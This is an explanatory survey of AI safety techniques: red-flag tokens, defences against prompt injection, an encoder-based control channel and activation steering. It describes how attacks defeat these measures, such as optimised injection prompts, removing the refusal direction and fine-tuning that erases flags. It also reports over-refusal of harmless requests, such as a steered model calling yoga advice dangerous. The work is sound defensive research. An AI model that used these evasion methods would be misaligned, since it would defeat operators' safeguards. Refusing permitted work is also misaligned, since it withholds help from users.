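Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5, on the training requests in HarmBench, with 32 harmful answers to each, and on 5,000 harmless examples. Their software raised an alarm when the token's probability exceeded 0.001 for Llama and Phi, or 0.01 for Mistral, even if the model did not emit the token. This probability is better understood as a score than as the probability of harm, and a developer has to find the cut-off for each model by experiment. If it were a real probability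 of harm, a threshold of 0.001 would make sense only for an operator who considered a missed harm 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

Checking every position also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each token in a harmless answer independently had a 0.01% chance of passing the threshold, about 5% of 500-token answers would trigger a false alarm.

The test used 159 harmful requests and 159 harmless ones. The defence was almost perfect against repeated sampling, in which the attacker asks up to 16 times, and against attacks that supply the opening words of the answer. It also did very well against prompts that another language model writes and revises, but helped only somewhat against automatically optimised prompts. Scores on general ability stayed close to those of the original models. A version adapted from Jain and colleagues, which put the flag only at the start, did clearly worse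 against the optimised prompts and slightly worse against the other attacks.

The combined rates count either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence, so they include the effect of the models' existing safety training. The token also caught harmful answers that the models had not refused. The evidence on false alarms is more limited, because only 40 of the harmless requests had wording similar to the harmful ones. A single mistake on these 40 would change their false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points.

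### Harmfulness tags and Safe Beam Search

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, moved the warning to pretraining. They inserted the same harmfulness tag at a random 5% of positions in passages that a classifier had marked as unsafe, whereas Korbak and colleagues had put one tag before each sentence. They left safe passages untagged. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

The researchers changed how the 1.7-billion-parameter model generates text so that it would use what it had learned about the tag. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the $k$ most probable results. Before choosing those $k$, Safe Beam Search runs the model once more on each extended answer $y'$ to find $p_\theta(\tau \mid y')$, the probability that the tag $\tau$ would come next. It discards the half of the candidates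 with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the $k$ most probable of the rest.

This removes the need for a threshold, but the software always discards half the candidates, so it discards harmless continuations for a question about lentil soup and keeps the less harmful half even when every candidate is harmful. It also takes more computation, because with $N$ possible next tokens for each of $k$ beams, the model has to evaluate $kN$ candidates at every step instead of $k$.

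The tag was one of several changes to the training data. The researchers also rewrote harmful web pages with explanations of the danger, turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons. Before any instruction training, the attack success rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for the model trained on the changed data. After ordinary safety training, both rates were near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model, compared with 20.0% for a model with all the changes except the tag and about 8% for the model with all of them, so the other changes account for more of the improvement than the tag.

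A model trained only on the safest text did worst, at 43.8%. This supports the idea that a model that has never seen harmful text may not learn how to respond to it, which is the reason for tagging such text instead of deleting it.

Maini and colleagues found no apparent increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

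### Whether a classifier would miss the same requests

A warning token is most useful alongside an external filter if the two make different mistakes, because a second detector that misses the same requests adds nothing. The workshop version of the red flag work, *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, claims that combining the token with a classifier reduces correlated failures.

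A good argument for this approach is that the model that produces the token also has to understand the request. If it can answer in a rare language, it may also recognise harm in that language, whereas a small filter may not. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that two specialised filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some highly dangerous categories. Llama Guard, a well-known filter from Meta, did worse than every general model tested as a judge. But those general models were judging someone else's requests, which is a different task from flagging their own answers partway through, perhaps under attack.

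The token also depends on the activations that produce the answer, so one attack could disable both the warning and the model's refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues tested an attack that removes the refusal direction from a model's activations. Llama still emitted the red flag, but the attack suppressed it on Mistral and Phi. The attack requires access to the weights, and an attacker with that access could ignore the flag anyway. Still, the result shows that a model's refusals and warnings can fail together, while a separate classifier would be unaffected.

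The claim is still unsettled because Xhonneux and colleagues did not include a separate classifier among their baselines. A proper test would run both detectors on the same requests and count how many of the token's misses the classifier catches. Hu (2026) has built most of what this test needs. Hu combined seven existing safety tests into a balanced benchmark called Safety-Flag and ran 13 systems on it, including six general models and four dedicated filters. The benchmark includes every system's decision and confidence score for each item, so a researcher could add a red flag model and compare its misses with the filters'. Until someone does this, an operator should assume that the two detectors' mistakes overlap.

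A model may not need a trained token to check its own output. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei had models monitor and correct their answers during generation, without further training. The attack success rate fell from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tests of a red flag token should include such self-monitoring as a baseline, to show whether training the token is worth the effort.

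### Calibration, missed labels and later training

A token's probability is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it is about 0.3, the event happens about 30% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins and average the gaps between the mean prediction $\bar{p}_b$ and the actual frequency $f_b$ in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$:

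$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - f_b \rvert$$

Jain and colleagues found an error of 0.12 when they compared the refusal token's probability with how often the token appeared, and 0.27 when they compared predicted refusal rates with how often the model refused. Neither figure measures whether the model should have refused, which the threshold formula requires.

Dividing all the logits by 2 before the softmax lowered the errors to 0.11 and 0.23. This also moves requests across a fixed threshold. If the refusal and respond tokens are the only likely ones, the refusal token's probability for the invented scam email "for a novel" would rise from 0.12 to 0.27, and the model would refuse the request at a threshold of 0.2. An operator who rescales the probabilities therefore has to choose the threshold again.

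When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about time, such as those about events after its training data ended, its refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from almost none to about 15%. The refusal token did little to prevent this when the data contained many refusals, but adding an equal number of answerable questions about dates solved the problem. A model can also emit the token for the wrong category. The researchers found that this often happened with humanizing requests, such as those for stock tips, so changing the humanizing threshold had no effect on the mislabeled requests.

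Xhonneux and colleagues trained their model on single exchanges, but found that the red flag token worked no worse when a harmful request came after several harmless turns, in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens. Their training and test requests both came from HarmBench, so this is weak evidence that the token works on unfamiliar kinds of harm. An operator needs labelled examples from each new subject, language or type of user to check the threshold.

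Those labels can also be wrong. Maini and colleagues scored each passage with two classifiers and used the higher score, which reduces missed harms but produces more false positives. While choosing the classifiers, they rejected Llama 3.1 8B after it gave a light-hearted article about robotic sunglasses a danger score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation. Missed harms are worse than false positives, because a harmful passage without a tag trains the model not to emit a warning on such text. The model then misses the same harms as the classifier, which is another reason to doubt that the two fail independently.

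Later fine-tuning can break the model's association between the token and harmful content. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during instruction training, the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they introduced it during pretraining. They conclude that tags added late are brittle. The comparison may exaggerate how brittle they are, because the late-tagged model had standard pretraining and so apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

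Xhonneux and colleagues found a way to restore a late-trained token. They stored the red-flag training in a LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that a developer can keep separate from the model and add back at any time. They then fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples, as an attacker might through a fine-tuning service, and added the module afterwards. The model could again flag harmful answers, although catching more of them still meant more false alarms. A module for the version that used the flag only at the start performed poorly.

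Adding the module did not undo useful training either. A model fine-tuned on mathematics scored 61.0% without the module, 62.2% with it and 59.4% with it applied twice. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could therefore add the module to each customer's model before deploying it, then check that the flag still appears on known harmful requests.

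## Keeping user text out of the control channel

Ordinary text can stop a trained control token from working, as can later fine-tuning. The token shares one sequence with the user's messages, the web pages the model reads and the output of its tools, and text from any of these sources can imitate the token or outweigh its effect. Such text can also interfere with warning tokens, because the model computes their probability from the same sequence.

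*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in early telephone networks. Telephone equipment used a 2,600 Hz tone to signal that a caller had hung up, and sent it over the same line as the conversation. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone, so people could use it to make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving signals to a separate channel that sounds from a caller could not reach. Researchers have tried to give language models a similar separation, first in the software that prepares the input, then in training, and most recently in the architecture.

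### Stripping reserved tokens

The simplest protection is to delete any text that the tokenizer would convert into a special token. In StruQ, an application passes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data to a front end as two separate inputs. The front end deletes the names of all reserved tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one name can join the characters on either side into another. It then joins the instruction and the cleaned data with the real tokens.

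The list should also include the names of any control tokens in the vocabulary, and any magic tokens, even though those are ordinary strings.

This kind of filter removes only exact matches, so the data can still contain markers that resemble the real ones, or a sentence that claims to come from the operator. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a well-written chat library can guarantee that no message leaves its assigned role, but imitations may still mislead the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to show that a passage's style can affect the role the model assigns it more than its role tokens do.

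### Training on structured queries

StruQ therefore also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. Each ordinary training example has an instruction $p$, some data $d$ and a response $r$. The researchers left half the examples unchanged. To the data in most of the others, they added the instruction $p'$ and data $d'$ from a different example:

$$(p,\; d,\; r) \;\rightarrow\; (p,\; d \,\|\, p' \,\|\, d',\; r)$$

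The symbol $\|$ means that one text follows another. The target is still $r$, the response to the real instruction. Some of these examples also contained imitation markers. Since $p$ and $p'$ come from the same collection, the one to follow can't be identified by its wording, and the model has to rely on position. The training data for DefensiveTokens was built the same way.

On Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, the success rate of every handwritten attack fell to 2% or less. Adding a written warning to the undefended Llama model's prompt had lowered the success rate of the strongest of these attacks only from 96% to 83%. Optimised attacks were harder to stop. Those that another language model wrote and revised still succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral, and those that used the model's own gradients succeeded more than half the time on both. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

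Chen and colleagues found that the starting values of the new role tokens mattered a great deal. Random values made the answers worse, so they started each token from the embedding of the word it replaced. DefensiveTokens, however, worked better with random values, so a developer has reason to test both.

Fixed tests can make this kind of training look more effective than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares existing defences on Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% when the attacker could revise each attempt after seeing the result. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, had single-digit rates in its original tests, but the rate was 78.8% when an attacker could make 800 attempts at each task.

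Chen, Peng and colleagues give two reasons for this failure. Meta-SecAlign learned from weak, fixed attacks, and its training loss kept the model close to the undefended version even on inputs with injections, where the undefended version is insecure. Their own loss instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the clean version of the same input as the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

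They also trained the model against attacks that another model had refined against the current version. Attacks on the resulting model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 8.8% of the time in the 800-attempt test, and the model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the stronger training attacks reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

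### Ranking instructions by source

StruQ suits programs that can separate instructions from data, but not chatbots, because few users would want to mark which parts of their messages are instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. For example, a car sales assistant should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks, but not to sell a car for a dollar.

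For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks, but the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

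OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally in *IH-Challenge*. Let $A$ be the set of responses that all higher-ranked sources allow, and $R$ the set that follows the next source's instructions. If the two sets overlap, the model must choose a response from $A \cap R$. Otherwise, it ignores those instructions and chooses from $A$.

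Suppose the system message requires an answer in JSON, a structured data format. A user can still ask for the text inside it to be in Spanish. If the user asks for plain prose instead of JSON, no response can satisfy both instructions, and the model should ignore the user's request.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program could check, while an attacker model wrote messages that conflicted with them. Some tasks counted a refusal as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing every message that contained a word such as "password". Across 16 tests, the share of responses that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people tried to make the model break the rules and adapted their attempts, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one response in eight still failed.

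The downside was a small loss in chat quality. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. The score on an existing over-refusal test hardly changed (0.91 before, 0.90 after).

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training models on five levels of instruction priority and reports that no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four. A control token in the system message might benefit from such a ranking, but these experiments concern written instructions, so a developer would have to test control tokens separately.

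### ASIDE: a different embedding for data

Role tokens mark only where a passage begins and ends, and the model has to keep track of everything in between. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token of the data instead. If a token belongs to an instruction, the model uses its ordinary embedding. If the same token belongs to data, the software first rotates the embedding by 90 degrees. It splits the list of numbers into pairs and changes each pair as follows:

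$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the developer has to fine-tune the model to use it. The operator's software controls whether a web page's words are rotated, so whoever writes the page can't undo the rotation by changing the wording.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. They measured how well each model followed an unrelated instruction in the instruction part of the input while ignoring the same instruction in the data part. ASIDE raised this separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models trained with role tokens and a written explanation, and usefulness stayed about the same.

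The gains against attacks were smaller. Average attack success rates on four tests of injected data fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. When the user was the attacker, success rates fell by about nine percentage points on two tests and by 2.7 points on a third, and did not change on a fourth.

Two further experiments suggest that the rotation itself is responsible. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished instructions from data with 100% accuracy at the first layer and remained more accurate in later layers than in the other versions. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them, also started at 100% but lost its advantage in later layers. In the second experiment, injected text was given ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, and an ASIDE model followed its instructions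 almost twice as often.

ASIDE requires the software to know in advance which text is data, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. It also leaves the data in the main sequence, so attention carries information from data tokens to the position where the model predicts its answer. A persuasive passage in the data can therefore still influence the answer.

### MANCELLE-3B: a control channel that text cannot write to

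Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, moved the control out of the text sequence. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and consists of a decoder and an encoder with 27 layers each. The decoder reads and writes text like an ordinary language model, while the encoder reads only a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have. Every decoder layer takes in the encoder's output through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention but gathers information from another network. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so text cannot change how it processes a given list.

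The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B, removed those that were unclear, too rare or too common, and grouped the rest. The final vocabulary has 844 units, each with a plain-language description. By comparison, the good and bad tokens used by Korbak and colleagues mark one distinction and appear in the text itself.

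Their argument for the separate channel starts from how an ordinary model predicts the next token $w$ from the preceding text $c$. Suppose the training data came from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer the source $s$ from the text:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, s)$$

Whoever writes the text controls the first factor, the guess about the source. As an invented example, suppose a slang word has a 1% chance of coming next on Wikipedia and a 20% chance on Reddit. If the text so far suggests a 10% chance of Reddit, the word's probability is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20$, or 2.9%. A few Reddit-like sentences could raise the chance of Reddit to 90% and the word's probability to 18.1%. If the operator supplies $s$ through the encoder, the model predicts

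$$P(w \mid c, s)$$

and the guess drops out. With $s$ set to Wikipedia, the probability stays at 1% in this simplified case. In practice the text still affects the prediction, since $c$ remains in the formula, but it no longer determines $s$.

The model must also learn to use the channel. During pretraining, the researchers split documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and computed each segment's features from the segment itself. The encoder therefore received information about text that the decoder had not yet predicted. If $C$ is the preceding text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its features, the lowest achievable loss falls by

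$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $I$ is the information that the features add to the text. To increase this amount, the researchers cut documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. At those points, the preceding text was a poor guide and the features were much more useful.

When the finished model writes an answer, it predicts the features of each upcoming segment and passes them to its encoder. The operator's software steers the model by mixing in other features, which it derives from example texts or a one-sentence description.

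### How well the separate channel held up

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 50 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. One was "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the intended concept. Attackers then added text to the requests to remove the concept from the answers while keeping them fluent.

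The first attacker was a language model that could revise its text up to eight times for each concept. The second was a model trained for the task, and the table shows how many successfully steered concepts it broke. The third could optimise input embeddings directly, which requires access to the weights.

| Steering method | Score before and after first attack | Score kept | Concepts broken by second | Score kept under third |
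|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, from examples | 1.33, 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, from a description | 1.16, 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, written prompt | 1.24, 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, written prompt | 1.22, 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow the prompt | 1.66, 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |

Qwen and SmolLM3 are stronger models than MANCELLE-3B, yet the first attacker removed most of the effect of their prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia on the same steered conversations as MANCELLE-3B, but wrote the concept in the prompt. Pythia kept 85% of its score and ended with a higher score than MANCELLE-3B, so fine-tuning alone can provide good resistance to a weak attacker. The separate channel's advantage is clearer under the two stronger attacks.

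A smaller experiment with models of about 400 million parameters is a closer comparison. After the attacks, steering from examples scored between 1.25 and 1.50 on the version with an encoder. No steering method scored above 0.83 on an ordinary model of similar size trained on the same documents.

These concepts are general subjects. The tests did not measure whether the channel can make a model refuse harmful requests, or do so without over-refusal. MANCELLE-3B is therefore evidence for the design, but not yet evidence that it works as a safety control. Text can also enter the channel indirectly, because the model predicts its own features from the text. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the weights. The second attacker could use this route and still broke few concepts.

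The model's general ability was somewhat lower, with a combined benchmark score of 0.317 against 0.338 for a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and 0.431 for Qwen. The researchers attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating their training data almost ten times. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller version scored 0.154 while the ordinary model trained on the same documents scored 0.221.

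Labelling enough text to pretrain in a single pass, without repeating any of it, would take about half as much computation as the pretraining run itself. A developer would also have to pretrain a new model, whereas ASIDE and instruction-hierarchy training work on existing ones.

The one-way connection does not protect against someone who can write to the model's internals. The researchers subtracted a concept's direction from the residual stream and measured how much of the concept they could remove while the answers kept at least 80% of their fluency. They removed up to 39% from MANCELLE-3B when steering from examples, and between 10% and 65% from the ordinary models, depending on the steering method. When an attacker could also set the extra vectors that MANCELLE-3B adds in 14 of its layers, the attack removed 72% of the concept score.

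## Building a steering vector

Unlike MANCELLE-3B's control channel, a steering vector works on an existing model. A developer can compute one in minutes without changing any weights.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write examples that show the desired behaviour and examples that show the opposite.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer and one token position.
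3. Average the activations for each group and subtract the undesired average from the desired one.
4. Try the result at different layers and strengths on held-out examples, which played no part in the first three steps.
5. Add the vector at the chosen layer while the model generates its answers.

Researchers call the third step difference of means. If $h$ is an activation, the steering vector is

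$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{desired}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{undesired}})$$

and the fifth step replaces each activation with

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

where $a$ is the steering strength. A negative $a$ pushes towards the undesired behaviour.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged $(3, 1)$ for polite answers and $(1, 1)$ for rude ones. The steering vector is the difference, $(2, 0)$. Its second number is zero because the two averages have the same second number. With a strength of 1.5, the software adds $(3, 0)$, which changes a new activation of $(0.5, 2)$ to $(3.5, 2)$. The activation's first number is now slightly above the polite average, and its second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, has not changed.

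### Adding a direction and removing one

A researcher can also remove an activation's component along a direction by setting that component to zero and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In the example, the component is the first number.

| Activation | After adding $1.5v$ | After subtracting $1.5v$ | After removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 2)$ | $(3.5, 2)$ | $(-2.5, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ |
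| $(3, 2)$ | $(6, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ |

Adding or subtracting the vector shifts every activation by the same amount. Removing the vector's direction sets each activation's component along it to zero, so the size of the shift varies. Removal needs no strength setting, but a developer can't use it to increase the trait the vector represents, such as politeness.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition because it ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. The activation $(3, 2)$ was already typical of polite answers, but addition shifts it by the same amount as the other one. Removal has a related problem because zero is not necessarily neutral. In the example, even rude answers average 1, so an activation at zero resembles neither group. Gates and activation capping avoid some of these mistakes.

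### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of steering under the name activation addition. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then added the difference at the first token position of new prompts. Zou and colleagues (2023) named the wider field representation engineering. They proposed several ways to find directions for concepts such as honesty and emotion, and difference of means was among those they tested.

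A single pair of prompts is a weak basis for a vector, because the prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, note that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They used hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the desired answer and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

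$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

This equals the difference of the two means, but the pairing ensures that the content of the questions cancels out. If the desired answer were usually "A", however, the letters would not fully cancel and the vector would partly represent the letter A, so a developer should balance how often each letter is the desired answer.

The researchers tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat models, which are now old. For three of these behaviours, the table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour on 50 held-out questions. Corrigibility means accepting correction or changes from people, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

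| Behaviour | Strength $-1$ | No steering | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Steering worked well for corrigibility, but the positive sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score instead of raising it. Combining a vector with a system prompt also gave mixed results. A prompt in favour of corrigibility raised the corrigibility score to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. For refusal, the prompt alone gave a score of 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it to 0.92.

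Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

Later work found that short artificial examples can be better than the model's real output. In a widely read demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit was equivalent to a form of steering. Astra had built the direction from pairs of short synthetic examples, one with repetition and one without, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own answers.

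The examples should also show the behaviour, not the model's description of it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector on four open models. It found that largely separate directions change what a model says about its risk-taking and what it does in a risky task. A vector built from questionnaire answers might therefore make a model describe itself as cautious without making it act cautiously.

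A developer can check whether a set of pairs is likely to steer reliably before using it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how closely each pair's difference matched the direction of the final vector across 36 datasets. Closer agreement predicted more reliable steering. Prompt style mattered less, as seven styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly.

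### One refusal direction, or several

In a well-known paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used difference of means to find a direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from a model's activations sharply reduced how often it refused harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too, which is why a refusal vector needs a gate. With the direction added, one model replied to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

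Researchers have since found that refusal is more complicated than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions, which combine several basis directions $b_i$ with weights that are never negative:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Every direction in such a cone strengthens refusal. The study found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, so a difference of means may give only one of many directions that work.

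Models also appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each, at different token positions. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. A gate that uses a probe to detect harmfulness may therefore keep working when refusals fail.

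Using several refusal directions may give an operator little separate control over different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 categories, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the question is unclear. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policies were more similar to each other than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The study's explanation is that all the categories share core refusal features, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. Jain and colleagues' refusal tokens gave an operator more separate control over each category.

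The single refusal direction may come partly from how developers write refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links nearly one-dimensional refusal to training data in which refusals begin with the same few words. More varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions, making it harder to disable for an attacker who has the weights. The geometry could therefore differ between models, and a result from 2024 may not hold for a newer one.

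### Choosing a layer

Steering at a poorly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all, as Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TopoSteer*. Early layers may not yet have computed the concept the vector represents, and few layers remain to act on a vector added near the end.

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of 1 and $-1$. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 was usually best in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the activations for refusing and complying answers first separated clearly at layer 10. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used similar reasoning to take its vector from layer 40 of a larger model. That layer was in the middle of a range where a probe was equally accurate, and half of the network came after it and could respond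 to the vector.

Such a search takes more computation than building the vector. Testing 32 layers at five strengths on 50 questions requires the model to produce 8,000 answers. The results can also be misleading if the developer measures the final effect on the same questions used to pick the layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did. Arditi and colleagues chose the layer and position on validation examples and kept the test examples separate.

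Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer without testing the vector at each one. Their method treats the difference in activations for each pair of examples as a point, and scores a layer by the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. Choosing layers this way led to more effective steering than using earlier scores, which measured how well the desired and undesired activations separate. A developer would still need held-out examples to choose the steering strength.

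Some researchers steer several layers at once. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering single layers, ranges of neighbouring layers and all layers together. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, adding the same vector at four layers produces roughly four times the shift of adding it at one, so the strength at each layer should be lower.

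The developer must also choose which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, while Arditi and colleagues steered every position, including those in the prompt.

### Choosing a strength

The size of the push depends on both the strength and the length of the vector, so the vector $(2, 0)$ at strength 1.5 gives the same push as $(1, 0)$ at strength 3. Activations also differ in size between models. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which changes the language a model answers in, uses a strength of 5 for a Llama model and 100 for a Gemma model. Strengths are easier to compare when the length of the push is given relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer.

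Too little strength does nothing visible, and too much ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out why in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. There, steering changes the probability of each next token $k$ as follows:

$$p_k(a) = \frac{p_k(0)\,e^{a M_k}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{a M_j}}$$

$M_k$ measures how much more likely the token is after the desired examples than after the undesired ones, as an average difference in log-probability. Suppose a vector for joy has $M = 0$ for "the", 1 for "nice" and 2 for "ecstatic", and that these are the only possible next tokens.

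| Strength | "the" | "nice" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

At a strength of 2, the model favours joyful words but still produces a mix of them. At 5, it produces "ecstatic" almost every time. As the strength increases, the word "nice" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it fits the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. This leaves a useful range of strengths in the middle, where unrelated words are already becoming less likely and the related ones are still varied. The researchers observed the same rise and fall in real models.

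At very high strengths, the rescaling in each layer also makes the model lose track of the prompt. If we rescale the earlier activation $(0.5, 2)$ to a length of 1, its second number is 0.97. After steering with $v = (2, 0)$, this falls to 0.50 at strength 1.5 and 0.05 at strength 20. If the second number held the subject of the user's question, later layers would receive almost none of it. In the limit, only the vector matters:

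$$\text{logits} \rightarrow \text{LN}(v)\,W^{\top}$$

where LN is the rescaling step and $W$ the unembedding matrix.

Steering too strongly can visibly degrade the text. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "murderous", "terror" and "deadly" for an "evil" vector, and "brilliant" and "absolutely" for a sycophancy vector. For some layers and concepts, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop. An operator should therefore look for answers that repeat a few words, fill up with punctuation or would fit any question equally well. Panickssery and colleagues saw a milder decline, with both human readers and GPT-4 rating the text as worse at higher strengths.

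Some damage occurs before any of these signs appear. Near zero, the model's loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the strength:

$$\Delta\text{CE}(a) \approx c\,a^2, \qquad c \ge 0$$

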